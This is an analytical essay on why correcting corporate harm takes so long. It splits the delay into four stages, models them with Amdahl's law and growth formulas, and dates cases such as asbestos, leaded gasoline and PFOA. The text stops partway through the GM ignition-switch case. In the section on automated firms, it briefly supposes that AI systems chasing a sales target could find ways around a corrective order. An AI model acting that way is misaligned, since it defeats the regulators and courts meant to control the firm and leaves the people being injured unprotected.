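# Four stages of correcting corporate harm: detection, attribution, mobilization and enforcement

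## The four stages and where the division comes from

Corporate harm is injury that a company's product or conduct causes to customers, workers, neighbours or investors. Correcting it means getting the company to stop, which can take decades after the first injury. This happened in many countries with asbestos, a mineral fibre that manufacturers put into insulation and that scars the lungs of people who breathe its dust. Somebody had to notice the illness, somebody had to trace it to the product, somebody with power over the manufacturer had to take the matter up, and the manufacturer had to change what it did. Reducing the total delay requires knowing which of these steps was slow, because a remedy for one kind of delay does nothing for another. Better medical records, for example, save little time if doctors spotted the illness early and most of the delay came from litigation.

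*Correction latency* is the time from first harm to the effective remedy, and it has four stages. *First harm* is the earliest date on which the product or conduct is now known to have injured someone. The *effective remedy* is the change that stops most of the continuing harm, such as a withdrawal, ban, redesign or binding order. Compensation alone does not count, since a manufacturer can pay its sick workers and go on exposing new ones.

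| Stage | What is going on | Event that ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | People suffer the harm, but nobody outside the company has recognized and recorded it | First outside report, such as a doctor's published case |
| Attribution | Outsiders look for the cause and for the company responsible | Accepted finding of cause, firm enough to act on |
| Mobilization | Victims, scientists, journalists and officials press for action | Formal start of action by a body with power over the company |
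| Enforcement | The proceeding runs its course and the company complies, or fights | Effective remedy in force |

Detection starts at first harm, and each later stage starts at the event that ends the previous one. The *longest stage* is the one that takes up the largest share of the correction latency, either in one case or across a group of cases.

Outside reports, formal proceedings and remedies usually leave a dated document. The accepted finding of cause is harder to date, because scientists seldom come to agree on a particular day and a manufacturer with money at stake has every reason to keep calling the question open. One historian might choose the first convincing study and another the first official endorsement of it. If the endorsement came ten years after the study, the first historian would count those years as mobilization and the second would count them as attribution.

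### Naming, blaming, claiming

This scheme derives mainly from a paper about how disputes reach the courts. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) objected that sociologists of law studied courts and officials and neglected what happens before there is a case. They begin with an injury that the victim has not noticed. For example, some people living downwind from a nuclear test site might have cancer from the radiation without knowing they are sick. They call this an "unperceived injurious experience".

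Getting from there to a dispute takes three steps. Naming is when a person tells herself that an experience has injured her. Blaming turns the perceived injury into a grievance, when she holds a person or organization at fault and believes something might be done about it. A complaint about the weather is therefore not a grievance. Claiming is asking the party she blames for a remedy. If that party rejects her claim, there is a dispute. Felstiner and his co-authors count a compromise offer as a partial rejection, and they also count delay if the claimant takes it for resistance.

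Their running example is asbestosis, the lung disease that asbestos dust causes. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a ground for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted. A worker who then holds his employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible has moved from naming to blaming.

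Most injuries never get that far. Felstiner and colleagues placed most of the losses at the early steps, and suspected that naming might matter more than any later decision. The size of the measured losses depends heavily on where counting starts. Miller and Sarat's *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* used a telephone survey of about 5,000 American households from January 1980. It started with people who already blamed someone, and of every 1,000 grievances, 718 led to a claim, 449 to a dispute, 103 to the use of a lawyer and 50 to a court filing. A more recent survey started with the injury itself. James Anderson and three co-authors at the research organization RAND screened more than 17,000 American adults and followed up roughly 3,000 who had suffered a significant injury or illness in 2017. Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, reported in 2025 that about 26 percent of this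 group blamed another party, about 7 percent sought compensation from that party and only about 2 percent sued. Not every missing claim is a failure, because much illness is nobody's fault.

In an interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *David Engel on the Myth Of the Litigious Society*, the law professor David Engel gave several reasons why people with a real complaint stay silent. Pain and medication sap their energy to act. Many victims do not know what made them ill, or put it down to fate or God's will, and a surprising number blame themselves. Others fear that their friends would shun them for suing. Engel also describes harms that everyone regards as normal. Cars backing up used to kill or injure several hundred children a year in the United States, and people accepted the blind spot behind a car as part of what a car was. Then a doctor who had killed his own child in this way campaigned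 for rear-view cameras and persuaded Congress. The deaths had already been reported, but people had not thought to blame the car's design, so in the table's terms the problem was attribution, not detection.

A funnel of this kind shows how many people drop out at each stage, not how long each stage takes, but the dropouts do contribute to delay. If each injury had an independent 7 percent chance of producing a claim, the company would receive its first claim, on average, at about the fourteenth injury. With a 2 percent chance of a lawsuit, the first lawsuit would come at about the fiftieth. This assumption is crude, partly because the 7 percent comes from a group that includes many illnesses no company caused. Still, where injuries are rare or slow to appear, it may take years for fourteen of them to emerge.

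### Barriers and lags

The legal scholar Herbert Kritzer recast the 1980 paper's steps as obstacles. *The Aftermath of Injury* (Kritzer, Bogart and Vidmar, 1991) describes a lawsuit as developing if the injured person gets over four barriers.

The recognition barrier stops people whose disease is undiagnosed and people who do not know they have legal rights in the matter. To cross the attribution barrier, people need information and a willingness to look outside themselves for the cause. For example, parents may see a birth defect as part of the normal course of life, or they may connect it with a treatment during pregnancy. The confrontation barrier comes next, between having a grievance and voicing it. People stop here because the loss is small, an insurer will cover it, they cannot afford a fight, or they dread one. The litigation barrier comes last. The courts must offer a remedy for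 this sort of claim, someone must pay the lawyer, and the claimant must put up with the delay and frustration of a case.

These barriers are higher for some kinds of harm than for others. In Miller and Sarat's survey, about 86 percent of grievances over accidents and damage led to a claim, compared with 29 percent of grievances over discrimination. Kritzer (2011), in *The antecedents of disputes*, reviewed research from several countries and found that the type of problem was the most important factor in whether people sought redress. The longest stage therefore probably varies with the kind of corporate harm.

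Economists came to a similar division by asking why governments respond late to a slump. Milton Friedman gave an early version in a June 1948 article, *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (reposted as Friedman, 2019). He split the total delay into the time between the need for action and the recognition of that need, the time between recognition and action, and the time between action and its effects. Textbooks often speak of recognition, decision and implementation lags instead. The last label does not quite match Friedman's third delay, which runs until the policy takes effect and may end well after officials finish implementing it.

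Friedman also conjectured that the policies a government can adopt quickly may be the slowest to take effect. A central bank can buy or sell securities at once, but he expected the results to take longest to arrive. Public works take a long time to start but then employ people almost immediately. He admitted that he had no trustworthy evidence on the length of these effects. Corporate remedies could show the same pattern. A regulator might obtain a warning label in months and wait years for users to change their habits, whereas a ban might take years to obtain and then end most of the harm within weeks. If so, the speed at which proceedings start is a poor guide to the total delay.

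### What the four-stage version adds

Neither of the earlier divisions quite fits a company that is injuring people. In Friedman's problem, nobody is trying to obstruct the response to a recession. A company can withhold its data during detection, pay for contrary studies during attribution, lobby against action during mobilization and appeal during enforcement. Any of the four stages may therefore be long because somebody is deliberately prolonging it, and we cannot tell resistance from ordinary slowness by the number of years alone.

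The 1980 paper includes an opponent but doesn't require that the outcome work. Felstiner and colleagues recognized that some victims of a defective product may want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but courts award only money for unintentional injuries, so a victim who wants a safer product gets an individual payment instead. A victim can name, blame, claim, sue and win while the product stays unchanged. The correction latency therefore runs until the effective remedy, not the verdict.

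The four stages also differ from naming, blaming and claiming in that they apply to the harm as a whole rather than to each person. One worker may name, blame and claim while thousands with the same disease have not begun. In the four stages, a single outside report ends detection for everyone, even if most of the victims never hear of it.

The four stages are an analytic scheme for sorting dates, not an established measure with tested rules. Drawing the boundaries elsewhere would give different stage lengths for the same history.

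### Where the boundaries give trouble

*Private knowledge* is what the company knows about the harm before outsiders do, and it supplies a second possible starting date. Suppose a product first injures someone in year 0, the manufacturer's own doctors work out the cause in year 5, and an outside physician publishes a report in year 12. Detection lasted twelve years by the definition above. For the last seven, though, the company's doctors understood the harm but outsiders had not been told. A *whistleblower*, an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, could have shortened the stage. A company may even learn of a danger from its own tests before first harm. Felstiner and colleagues touch on this when they urge researchers to look for manipulation of information by those responsible for the radiation in their test-site example, though they do not build it into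 their stages. The date of private knowledge is also often hard to fix, because a laboratory technician may suspect something years before the board hears of it, and it is not obvious whose knowledge counts as the company's.

Stages also overlap. A regulator may open proceedings while scientists are still arguing about the cause, so attribution and enforcement happen at the same time and mobilization has no clear length of its own. Researchers who study lawsuits have had the same problem. Miller and Sarat could not separate recognizing a problem from blaming someone for it, because they questioned people after the fact. Kritzer, who calls the sequence of barriers an abstraction from a more complex reality, cites research in which people decided to seek compensation before they settled on who was at fault. Something like this could happen with a corporate harm if a large lawsuit paid for the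 studies that established the cause. The boundary events could still be dated, but they would be in the wrong order.

A case can also go backwards. Felstiner and colleagues call the transformations they describe unstable, and note that the end of one dispute may create a new grievance. For example, a court might strike down a ban on a company's product because the evidence of cause was too weak, which would return the case to attribution. Or the company might replace a banned ingredient with a similar one that does the same damage. Whether the replacement prolongs the old harm or starts a new one, with its own first harm and detection stage, is a matter of judgment, and that judgment can change the measured time to correction by decades.

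### Automated firms

An *automated firm* is a company in which AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions that employees and managers used to handle. A company whose staff use AI tools but still make the decisions themselves is not an automated firm. There is little reason to expect automation to lengthen or shorten all four stages equally, because they depend on different people, many of whom do not work for the company.

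Software that reads every complaint as it arrives could detect a pattern of injuries sooner than an overworked claims department. But the detection stage ends only when an outsider makes a record, and a firm with few employees has few potential whistleblowers. If harm is detected sooner inside the firm but reported outside no faster, the likely result is a longer period of private knowledge, perhaps held in a log that no human has read.

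Attribution could become easier or harder. An investigator who could get full records of each decision could reconstruct what a firm did. But if the harm arises from interactions between several firms' systems, no single firm's records would explain it. Victims who cannot identify anyone who made a decision may call the harm bad luck, as Engel's injured people do.

Legislatures, agencies and courts set their own schedules, so automation inside the firm would not by itself speed up mobilization. Automation might slow mobilization if it let the firm produce objections and legal filings at almost no cost.

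Enforcement looks like the stage that could be shortened the most. A manufacturer may have to retool a factory to comply with an order, whereas an automated firm might change a rule throughout its operations in an afternoon. In his article, Friedman favoured taxes and benefits that adjust automatically as incomes fall, because then nobody has to recognize the slump first. A firm could likewise go further and have a built-in rule that halts sales once reported injuries pass some threshold. Such a rule would depend on an accurate count of injuries, and somebody would have to set the threshold. Changing a rule quickly also doesn't guarantee an effective remedy. If the firm's systems are still working toward the sales target that led to the harm, they may find another way to reach it that the order does not cover.

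## How the lengths of the stages add up

Automation would probably shorten some of the four stages and leave others alone, so its effect on the total depends on how much each stage contributes. In the simplest case the stages follow one another, and the correction latency T is the sum of detection (D), attribution (A), mobilization (M) and enforcement (E):

T = D + A + M + E

In a hypothetical case, detection takes 4 years, attribution 6, mobilization 10 and enforcement 5, for a total of 25 years. Mobilization is the longest stage, at 40 percent of the total. If software reading hospital records picked up the first injury on the day it happened, detection would take no time. With the other stages unchanged, correction would still take 21 years, a saving of 16 percent.

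### Speeding up one stage

The general rule comes from computing. If a stage takes a share p of the total and becomes k times faster, it now lasts pT/k, while everything else still lasts (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speedup:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

In the example, detection takes 4 of the 25 years, so p = 4/25 = 0.16. If detection becomes ten times faster, the speedup is 1/(0.84 + 0.016), or about 1.17, and T falls to 21.4 years. If it becomes instant, the speedup is 1/0.84, or about 1.19, so making detection more than ten times faster adds little. Halving mobilization does more than making detection instant, because mobilization's share is 0.4. The speedup is then 1/(0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25, and T falls to 20 years.

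This is Amdahl's law, named after the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, Amdahl (1967) argued against relying on many processors working in parallel. About 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. He thought engineers might halve this overhead but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would then limit a computer to five to seven times the sequential rate, no matter how many processors did the other work. His paper contains no equations. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, wrote the argument as the formula above, with the number of processors in place of k.

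Software development offers a recent measured example. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted AI tools. With the full set of tools, developers recorded 180 percent more code changes and worked on 50 percent more projects, but the number of releases rose by only 30 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to the need for people to review the code and manage the release. They measured output rather than waiting time, so the study doesn't directly test the formula, but the results match what one would expect when a much faster early stage feeds later stages that have sped up far less.

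Gustafson accepted the law's arithmetic but objected to how people used it. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three physical simulations on 1,024 processors and got speedups of more than 1,000, where the formula would have allowed roughly 110 to 200. The formula holds for a fixed task, but people who get more processors usually choose a bigger task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same contrast to AI agents, which may get through more routine problems in a given time without finishing any fixed problem much sooner. A regulator that could detect hazards more easily might find hundreds of small ones that it used to miss. That would be a benefit, but correcting the harm from one particular product is a fixed task, so Amdahl's limit still holds for the people that product is injuring.

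### From years to injuries

A year of delay does more harm when the product is injuring more people. Suppose the hypothetical product injures r = 100 people a year at first. If that rate never changes, total harm is r × T, so instant detection cuts it by the same 16 percent, from 2,500 injuries to 2,100.

A product that is gaining customers may injure more people every year. If the rate grows continuously at g a year, it reaches r × e^(gt) after t years, where e is about 2.718. Adding up the injuries from first harm to effective remedy gives:

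total harm = (r/g)(e^(gT) − 1)

The physicist Al Bartlett published this formula for the amount of a resource that people use up while consumption grows steadily (Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*). With g = 0.1, the yearly number of injuries doubles about every seven years, and the two latencies give:

- 25 years: (100/0.1)(e^2.5 − 1) = 1,000 × 11.18 = about 11,180 injuries
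- 21 years: (100/0.1)(e^2.1 − 1) = 1,000 × 7.17 = about 7,170 injuries

Cutting the same four years now prevents about 36 percent of the harm, even though only about 490 injuries occurred during the original detection stage. Instant detection brings the remedy forward, so it prevents the injuries of the last four years, when the product was doing the most damage. In this model, cutting a year from enforcement prevents exactly as much harm as cutting a year from detection.

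Automation could raise g, for example if an automated firm could copy a harmful practice into every market at once. If g doubles to 0.2 and correction still takes 25 years, total harm is (100/0.2)(e^5 − 1) = 500 × 147.4, or about 73,700 injuries. That is more than six times as many as before. To find the latency that would bring the total back to 11,180, we can solve the formula for T, as Bartlett did to find when a resource would run out. With H for total harm:

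T = (1/g) × ln(gH/r + 1) = 5 × ln(0.2 × 11,180/100 + 1) = 5 × ln(23.4) = about 15.8 years

Correction would have to come some nine years sooner, after about 16 years instead of 25, just to keep total harm where it was.

| Change to the invented case | Latency in years | Injuries, constant rate | Injuries, g = 0.1 | Injuries, g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 2,500 | 11,180 | 73,700 |
| Instant detection | 21 | 2,100 | 7,170 | 32,800 |
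| Mobilization halved | 20 | 2,000 | 6,390 | 26,800 |
| Instant detection and instant enforcement | 16 | 1,600 | 3,950 | 11,800 |

The bottom row is most relevant to automated firms, because detection and enforcement are the stages that software seems most likely to shorten. Even if both took no time, slightly more people would be injured at the doubled growth rate than were injured during the original 25-year correction at the old rate.

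Some real harms have grown almost this fast for decades. Deaths from unintentional drug overdoses rose from 1.13 per 100,000 people in 1979 to 16.96 in 2016, according to figures from Jalal, Buchanich and colleagues in *Changing dynamics of the drug overdose epidemic in the United States*, reported by the medical news site MDedge. That gives a g of about 0.07, though the figures cover every kind of drug and no single company caused the rise. Counts of AI incidents have risen faster. According to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, which would make g about 0.44. But the database counts reports, and one year's rise may reflect public attention as much as new injuries.

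At g = 0.2, the hypothetical product would be injuring nearly 15,000 people a year by the end, and it would eventually run out of new customers. If growth levels off early, the saving from a shorter latency falls back towards 16 percent. The formula also counts an injury when the product causes it rather than when the victim falls ill. With a slow disease such as asbestosis, people may keep falling ill for decades after the remedy.

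### When stages overlap

The stage lengths add up to the total time as long as the events that mark the start and end of each stage happen in order. But if shortening one stage changes the length of another, the total won't fall by the amount saved in the first stage.

Suppose that campaigners in the invented case start when the first report appears in year 4, before the cause is proven, and need ten years to get a regulator to act. Scientists establish the cause in year 10, the regulator opens proceedings in year 14, and the remedy takes effect in year 19. A historian with these dates would record six years of attribution and only four of mobilization, and name attribution as the longest stage. Yet if the scientists had found the cause at once, the regulator would still have acted in year 14. The recorded mobilization stage would have been ten years instead of four, and the total time would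 have been the same.

Project planners handle this problem by finding the critical path, the chain of jobs that sets the finishing date. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, called a job critical if it has no slack, so that any delay in it delays the whole project. Speeding up a job that has slack doesn't finish the project sooner. Swanson (1973), in *Linear programming*, added that if planners shorten a critical job far enough, a parallel chain becomes the critical one. If the campaigners in the example needed only five years, they would be ready in year 9 but would have to wait for the scientists until year 10. The remedy would arrive in year 15, only four years sooner, although the campaign would be five years shorter.

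Fixed calendars can have the same effect. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, notes that producing a design faster may save no time if the old design was already finished before its review slot. Likewise, proving cause in March instead of June saves no time if the legislature next sits in September.

### Going back a stage

Sometimes the stages happen out of order, as with C8, an industrial chemical also known as PFOA. In 2002 communities near a DuPont plant in West Virginia sued the company over C8 in their drinking water. In February 2005 a court approved a settlement that included a panel of three epidemiologists to find out whether C8 caused disease. A linked project measured C8 in the blood of about 69,000 people. The C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) reported a "probable link" (a connection that was more likely than not) between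 C8 and testicular and kidney cancer, but not between C8 and the other cancers considered.

If the lawsuit marks the formal start of action and the 2012 report marks the accepted finding of cause for these cancers, mobilization lasted minus ten years, because the lawsuit came first. According to the environmental campaign group EWG, the plant's emissions largely ended under a separate phase-out agreement between DuPont and the US Environmental Protection Agency. In a case like this, adding up the four stage lengths does little to explain what delayed the remedy.

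Other cases repeat some of the stages. Suppose that in the original 25-year example, there is a 30 percent chance that a court sends the case back to attribution at the end of enforcement. Each new round takes as long as the first and carries the same risk. One round of attribution, mobilization and enforcement takes 21 years, and the average number of rounds is 1/0.7. With 4 years for detection, the expected latency is therefore 4 + 21/0.7 = 34 years.

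Now suppose investigators halve attribution to three years by accepting weaker studies, and this raises the chance of a return to 40 percent. The expected latency is still 34 years (4 + 18/0.6).

A firm that keeps changing its product could also send a case back to an earlier stage, because it may be selling a new version by the time investigators have proved that the old one is dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this kind of mismatch for AI systems, comparing the usual interval between important changes with the time needed to assess and respond to them. The paper does not treat every such lag as a failure, since existing restrictions may already cover the new version, or the firm may hold it back until a response is ready.

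### Early detection on thin evidence

The first record of a harm may contain very little information. In drug regulation, *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* describes a safety signal as information that suggests a possible link between a medicine and a side effect. Investigators then need several more steps of data collection and analysis to assess whether the risk is real. If the signal comes earlier, they may just wait longer for the data. Suppose that proof of cause takes 1,000 cases and that 100 people are injured each year. Nobody can finish the proof before year 10, whether the first report came in year 4 or on the first day. Instant detection would then lengthen attribution from six years to ten and leave the 25-year total unchanged. This may be one reason faster reports of drug side effects did not bring faster withdrawals.

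Sensitive detectors can also overwhelm the investigators. *Between Spark and Silicon* gives a simple condition for avoiding this: the work that arrives each year must be less than the work the staff can do. An agency with ten investigators, each of whom needs three months per signal, can handle 40 signals a year. It keeps up if 30 arrive, but if new software sends it 60, the backlog grows by 20 a year. After five years, a new signal waits two and a half years before anyone opens it. Screening the signals first would help, but a crude screen may throw out the rare signal that matters.

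Regulators could instead act on early evidence and correct themselves later, much as car makers order production tools before the design is final. Terwiesch, Loch and De Meyer (2002), in *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering*, note that this saves time, but the rework can take up to half of a firm's engineering capacity. They recommend starting early and revising when rework is cheap and waiting is costly. By that reasoning, a temporary warning label is a better response to weak evidence than an order to rebuild a factory.

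### The longest stage and the cheapest one

The longest stage has the most time to cut, but it may not be the best place to start. Kelley and Walker told planners to speed up only critical jobs, starting with the one that added least to the cost. When they tested the method on the plan for a $10 million chemical plant, only about 10 percent of the jobs were critical. They calculated that the plant could be ready two months earlier at no extra cost, and another two months earlier for 1 percent more in direct costs. They thought a manager without this information would probably have rushed every job and asked for many times as much.

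Suppose that in the 25-year example, shortening detection by a year costs $2 million and shortening mobilization by a year costs $30 million. Detection should then be shortened first, even though mobilization is two and a half times as long, because a year saved in either stage prevents the same injuries. Detection may well be cheaper to shorten in practice. Satellites can now spot methane leaks, and *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts large numbers of social media posts about harm from AI. The software can pick up a complaint as soon as somebody posts it, so the remaining delay depends on when people choose to post.

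The cost of shortening mobilization is hard to predict. A scandal might shorten it for free, while a well-funded campaign might fail. If automation made the harm grow twice as fast, the correction would have to come nine years sooner. Faster detection could save at most four of those years, so at least five would have to come from attribution, mobilization or enforcement, whatever the cost.

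## Dated histories of five harms

The 25-year example used invented dates, but inspectors' reports, court filings and company letters document five real harms well enough to give approximate dates for each stage: asbestos, leaded gasoline, the Teflon chemical PFOA, a General Motors ignition switch and the sedative thalidomide. Much of the evidence on asbestos and leaded gasoline comes from *Late lessons from early warnings*, two reports (2001 and 2013) in which the European Environment Agency, an EU body, collected histories of hazards that governments were slow to control.

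### Asbestos

Asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879, and Turner Brothers had an asbestos factory in Rochdale, in northern England, from 1880. In *Asbestos*, a chapter of the 2001 report, Gee and Greenberg trace the earliest warning to Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors. Her 1898 report, which ends the detection stage, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that were plainly harming workers, and mentioned lung injuries that doctors had already blamed on the job. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen jagged particles like glass.

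A reasonable guess for the date of first harm from asbestos is 1890, give or take five years. In 1906 the London physician Montague Murray told a government inquiry about a 33-year-old asbestos worker he had first seen in 1899. The man had spent ten years in the carding room, where workers combed out the fibres, and said that he was the only survivor of the ten people there when he started. The others had died at about thirty. Murray had only the man's word for this, but if it was true, people were probably dying by the early 1890s.

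Attribution then took 32 years, largely because nobody followed up the warnings. Murray told the inquiry that factories now took considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling dust, so the disease was less likely, and the committee left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. It did not trace the nine dead colleagues or examine the people still working at the factory. Deane had already explained that such checks mattered because every unhealthy trade has a few old hands who seem to thrive, and you have to look at death rates to tell whether they are typical. The British Factory Department looked again twice by 1917 and found too little evidence to go further. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers, presumably because an insurer can turn a customer away on a suspicion that would not justify regulating an industry.

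More deaths in Rochdale and several medical papers led to a proper study. Merewether and Price, both factory inspectors, examined 363 workers. They reported in 1930 that 66 percent of those with 20 or more years in the job had asbestosis, compared with none of those with less than four years. Dust rules followed in 1931, so mobilization took about a year.

Enforcement took 68 years. The 1931 rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although the workers who installed insulation were at greater risk, and the government brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. Meanwhile, Richard Doll, an epidemiologist whom Turner Brothers had asked to study its Rochdale workers, found ten times the normal risk of lung cancer among those exposed for 20 years or more. He published in 1955, although the company's directors tried to stop him. In New York, Irving Selikoff could not get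 company records, so he used trade union records. Of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis. Some had mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is otherwise very rare. By 1964, when Selikoff presented these results, most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

The British government updated its asbestos rules in 1969 without taking cancer into account. Press and television coverage, and a member of parliament's complaint about one factory, led it to appoint a committee in 1976. The committee reported in 1979, but the government carried out its recommendations only after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for a few months. The full ban took effect in 1999. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos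 in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have had about 34,000 fewer victims than the 52,600 expected.

In the United States, courts did more than regulators to reduce asbestos use. White's *Asbestos and the Future of Mass Torts* dates the first victory by an insulation worker over the large manufacturers to 1973, in *Borel v. Fibreboard*. Another 25,000 product lawsuits followed within a decade. Without a general ban, American asbestos consumption fell from 750,000 metric tons in 1974 to about 25,000 in 1994. White notes that consumption fell more slowly in Europe, where few sick workers received compensation and producers faced little pressure.

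The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued an asbestos ban in 1989, but a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned it in 1991. According to Bunk's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S*, the court objected to the agency's procedure, and the EPA did not try again in the anti-regulatory mood of the 1990s. Congress strengthened the law in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos. Chemical industry associations challenged this rule as too strict, while a union and health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026), the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the petitions because none of the challengers had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitled them to sue. The court did not consider whether the rule was sound. The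 ban therefore stands, but it does not cover asbestos already in buildings, which *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) describes as still unregulated.

### Leaded gasoline

In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead, a liquid additive, stopped car engines from knocking. Sales of leaded gasoline began in 1923. In 1924 the additive killed workers at plants in Ohio and New Jersey, including five at a Standard Oil refinery in October. Some of the dying men hallucinated and had to be put in straitjackets. Newspapers reported the deaths within days, and detection took less than a year.

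Everyone agreed that the concentrated additive had poisoned these men, but not on whether exhaust would slowly poison everyone else. At a conference that the US Surgeon General called in 1925, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson and others warned that it would. An expert committee then spent some months examining drivers and garage workers, and in January 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban. It asked for further research as more cars came into use. Slow lead poisoning was unlikely to show up in a few months, so detecting it depended almost entirely on that later research.

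Le Menestrel and Rode recount in *Why did business not react with precaution to early warnings?* that for more than 40 years only General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, conducted and funded the relevant studies. General Motors also restricted what the US Bureau of Mines could publish. The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that lead occurred naturally in the human body and did no harm below a certain level.

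The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured the age of the Earth and kept finding lead contamination in his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people naturally would, so Kehoe had mistaken polluted bodies for normal ones. Attribution took 49 years, ending in 1973 when the EPA concluded that lead from exhaust endangered health. That December the agency issued a schedule for reducing it. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored lower on intelligence tests, which strengthened the case on which the EPA had already acted.

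Mobilization took almost no time, partly because lead also ruins catalytic converters, which car makers needed in order to meet new limits on other pollutants. From 1974, large filling stations had to sell unleaded fuel to protect the converters. Ethyl sued over the health-based schedule and lost in 1976. The effective remedy came in January 1986, when a new EPA limit cut the lead allowed in a gallon by about 90 percent. Other countries took much longer, and Algeria, the last to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

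### PFOA

DuPont used PFOA, also called C8, to make the nonstick coating Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. The plant began releasing PFOA in 1951, according to *A Study of Reverse Causation*, an epidemiological paper on nearby residents. Nobody knows when PFOA first made a resident ill, so 1951 is the earliest possible date of first harm.

DuPont and 3M had reasons to worry about PFOA long before outsiders did. In 1961 DuPont's toxicologists found that it enlarged the livers of rats. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (2026) recounts that researchers at 3M, which supplied the chemical, found it in fish in the 1970s. In 1981, after 3M had seen eye defects in newborn rats, DuPont checked seven babies of women who worked with Teflon and found eye defects in two. By 1984 DuPont's staff had found PFOA in the tap water of nearby towns. In *The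 Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) studied once-secret industry documents on PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA. Companies had sold PFAS since the 1940s, but outsiders did not establish that the chemicals were toxic until the late 1990s.

The first outside record came from a farmer, Wilbur Tennant. In 1984 his family sold DuPont land that became a dump for the plant's waste. *The C8 Health Project* recounts the family's claim that chemicals from the dump killed almost 300 of their cattle and made the family ill. Tennant took this complaint to a lawyer, Robert Bilott, in 1998. A panel of vets, half of them chosen by DuPont, blamed the deaths on poor nutrition and care. Bilott did not find the name PFOA until 2000, in papers that DuPont had to hand over in the Tennants' lawsuit. PFOA was not on any list of regulated substances, so a regulator testing the stream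 would not have looked for it.

The residents' class action, filed in 2001 and certified in 2002, produced blood samples and the C8 Science Panel, but proving what PFOA did to people still took until 2012. *Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension "Probably Linked" to PFOA Contamination* (Holtcamp, 2012) reported that the panel's first "probable link" committed DuPont to spending up to $235 million on medical monitoring. Besides the two cancers, the panel linked PFOA to high blood pressure in pregnancy, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis and high cholesterol (Betts, 2014, *PFOA and High Cholesterol*). DuPont could not easily dismiss the findings as the other side's science because it had helped to choose the panel. *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology* (2025) disputes the links with kidney cancer and thyroid disease, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA as a human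 carcinogen in 2023.

DuPont and seven other manufacturers did not wait for the panel before joining an EPA programme that aimed to eliminate PFOA from products and factory emissions by 2015 (Nicole 2013, *PFOA and Cancer in a Highly Exposed Community*). If the effective remedy dates from 2015, enforcement took 13 years from the certification of the class action.

PFOA hardly breaks down, however, so it stays in water after the factories stop releasing it. In 2024 the EPA set a national drinking-water limit of 4 parts per trillion, with a 2029 deadline. The EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) would keep the limit but let water systems request two more years, until 2031. The EPA says many systems need time to test their water, raise money and build treatment equipment. The limits are also being challenged in court, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's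 *PFAS in Drinking Water* gives 18 September 2026 as the date of the oral arguments. A different rule applies to the makers of PFOA. It lists PFOA as a hazardous substance under the federal pollution cleanup law. Quinn (2026), in *Judges reject waste sector challenge to EPA’s PFAS hazardous designation*, reported in August that this rule had survived a court challenge. If the 2031 deadline counts as the remedy, correction will have taken 80 years.

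### The General Motors ignition switch

In some small cars that General Motors (GM) sold from 2002, a weak spring mechanism in the ignition switch let the key slip out of the "run" position when a knee bumped it or a heavy key ring pulled on it. The engine then cut out and the airbags would not inflate. The first death now linked to the switch was in November 2004, when a Saturn Ion hit a tree in Texas, killing Gene Erickson. The driver, Candice Anderson, pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide, and the death was officially blamed on her until a judge cleared her in 2014.

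A Wisconsin state trooper, Keith Young, wrote the first outside report that pointed to the switch. He investigated a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers in a Chevrolet Cobalt, found the key in the "accessory" position, and suggested in February 2007 that this was why the airbags had failed. Officials at the federal road-safety regulator considered investigating Cobalt airbags that year, but decided that the complaints did not stand out from those about similar cars.

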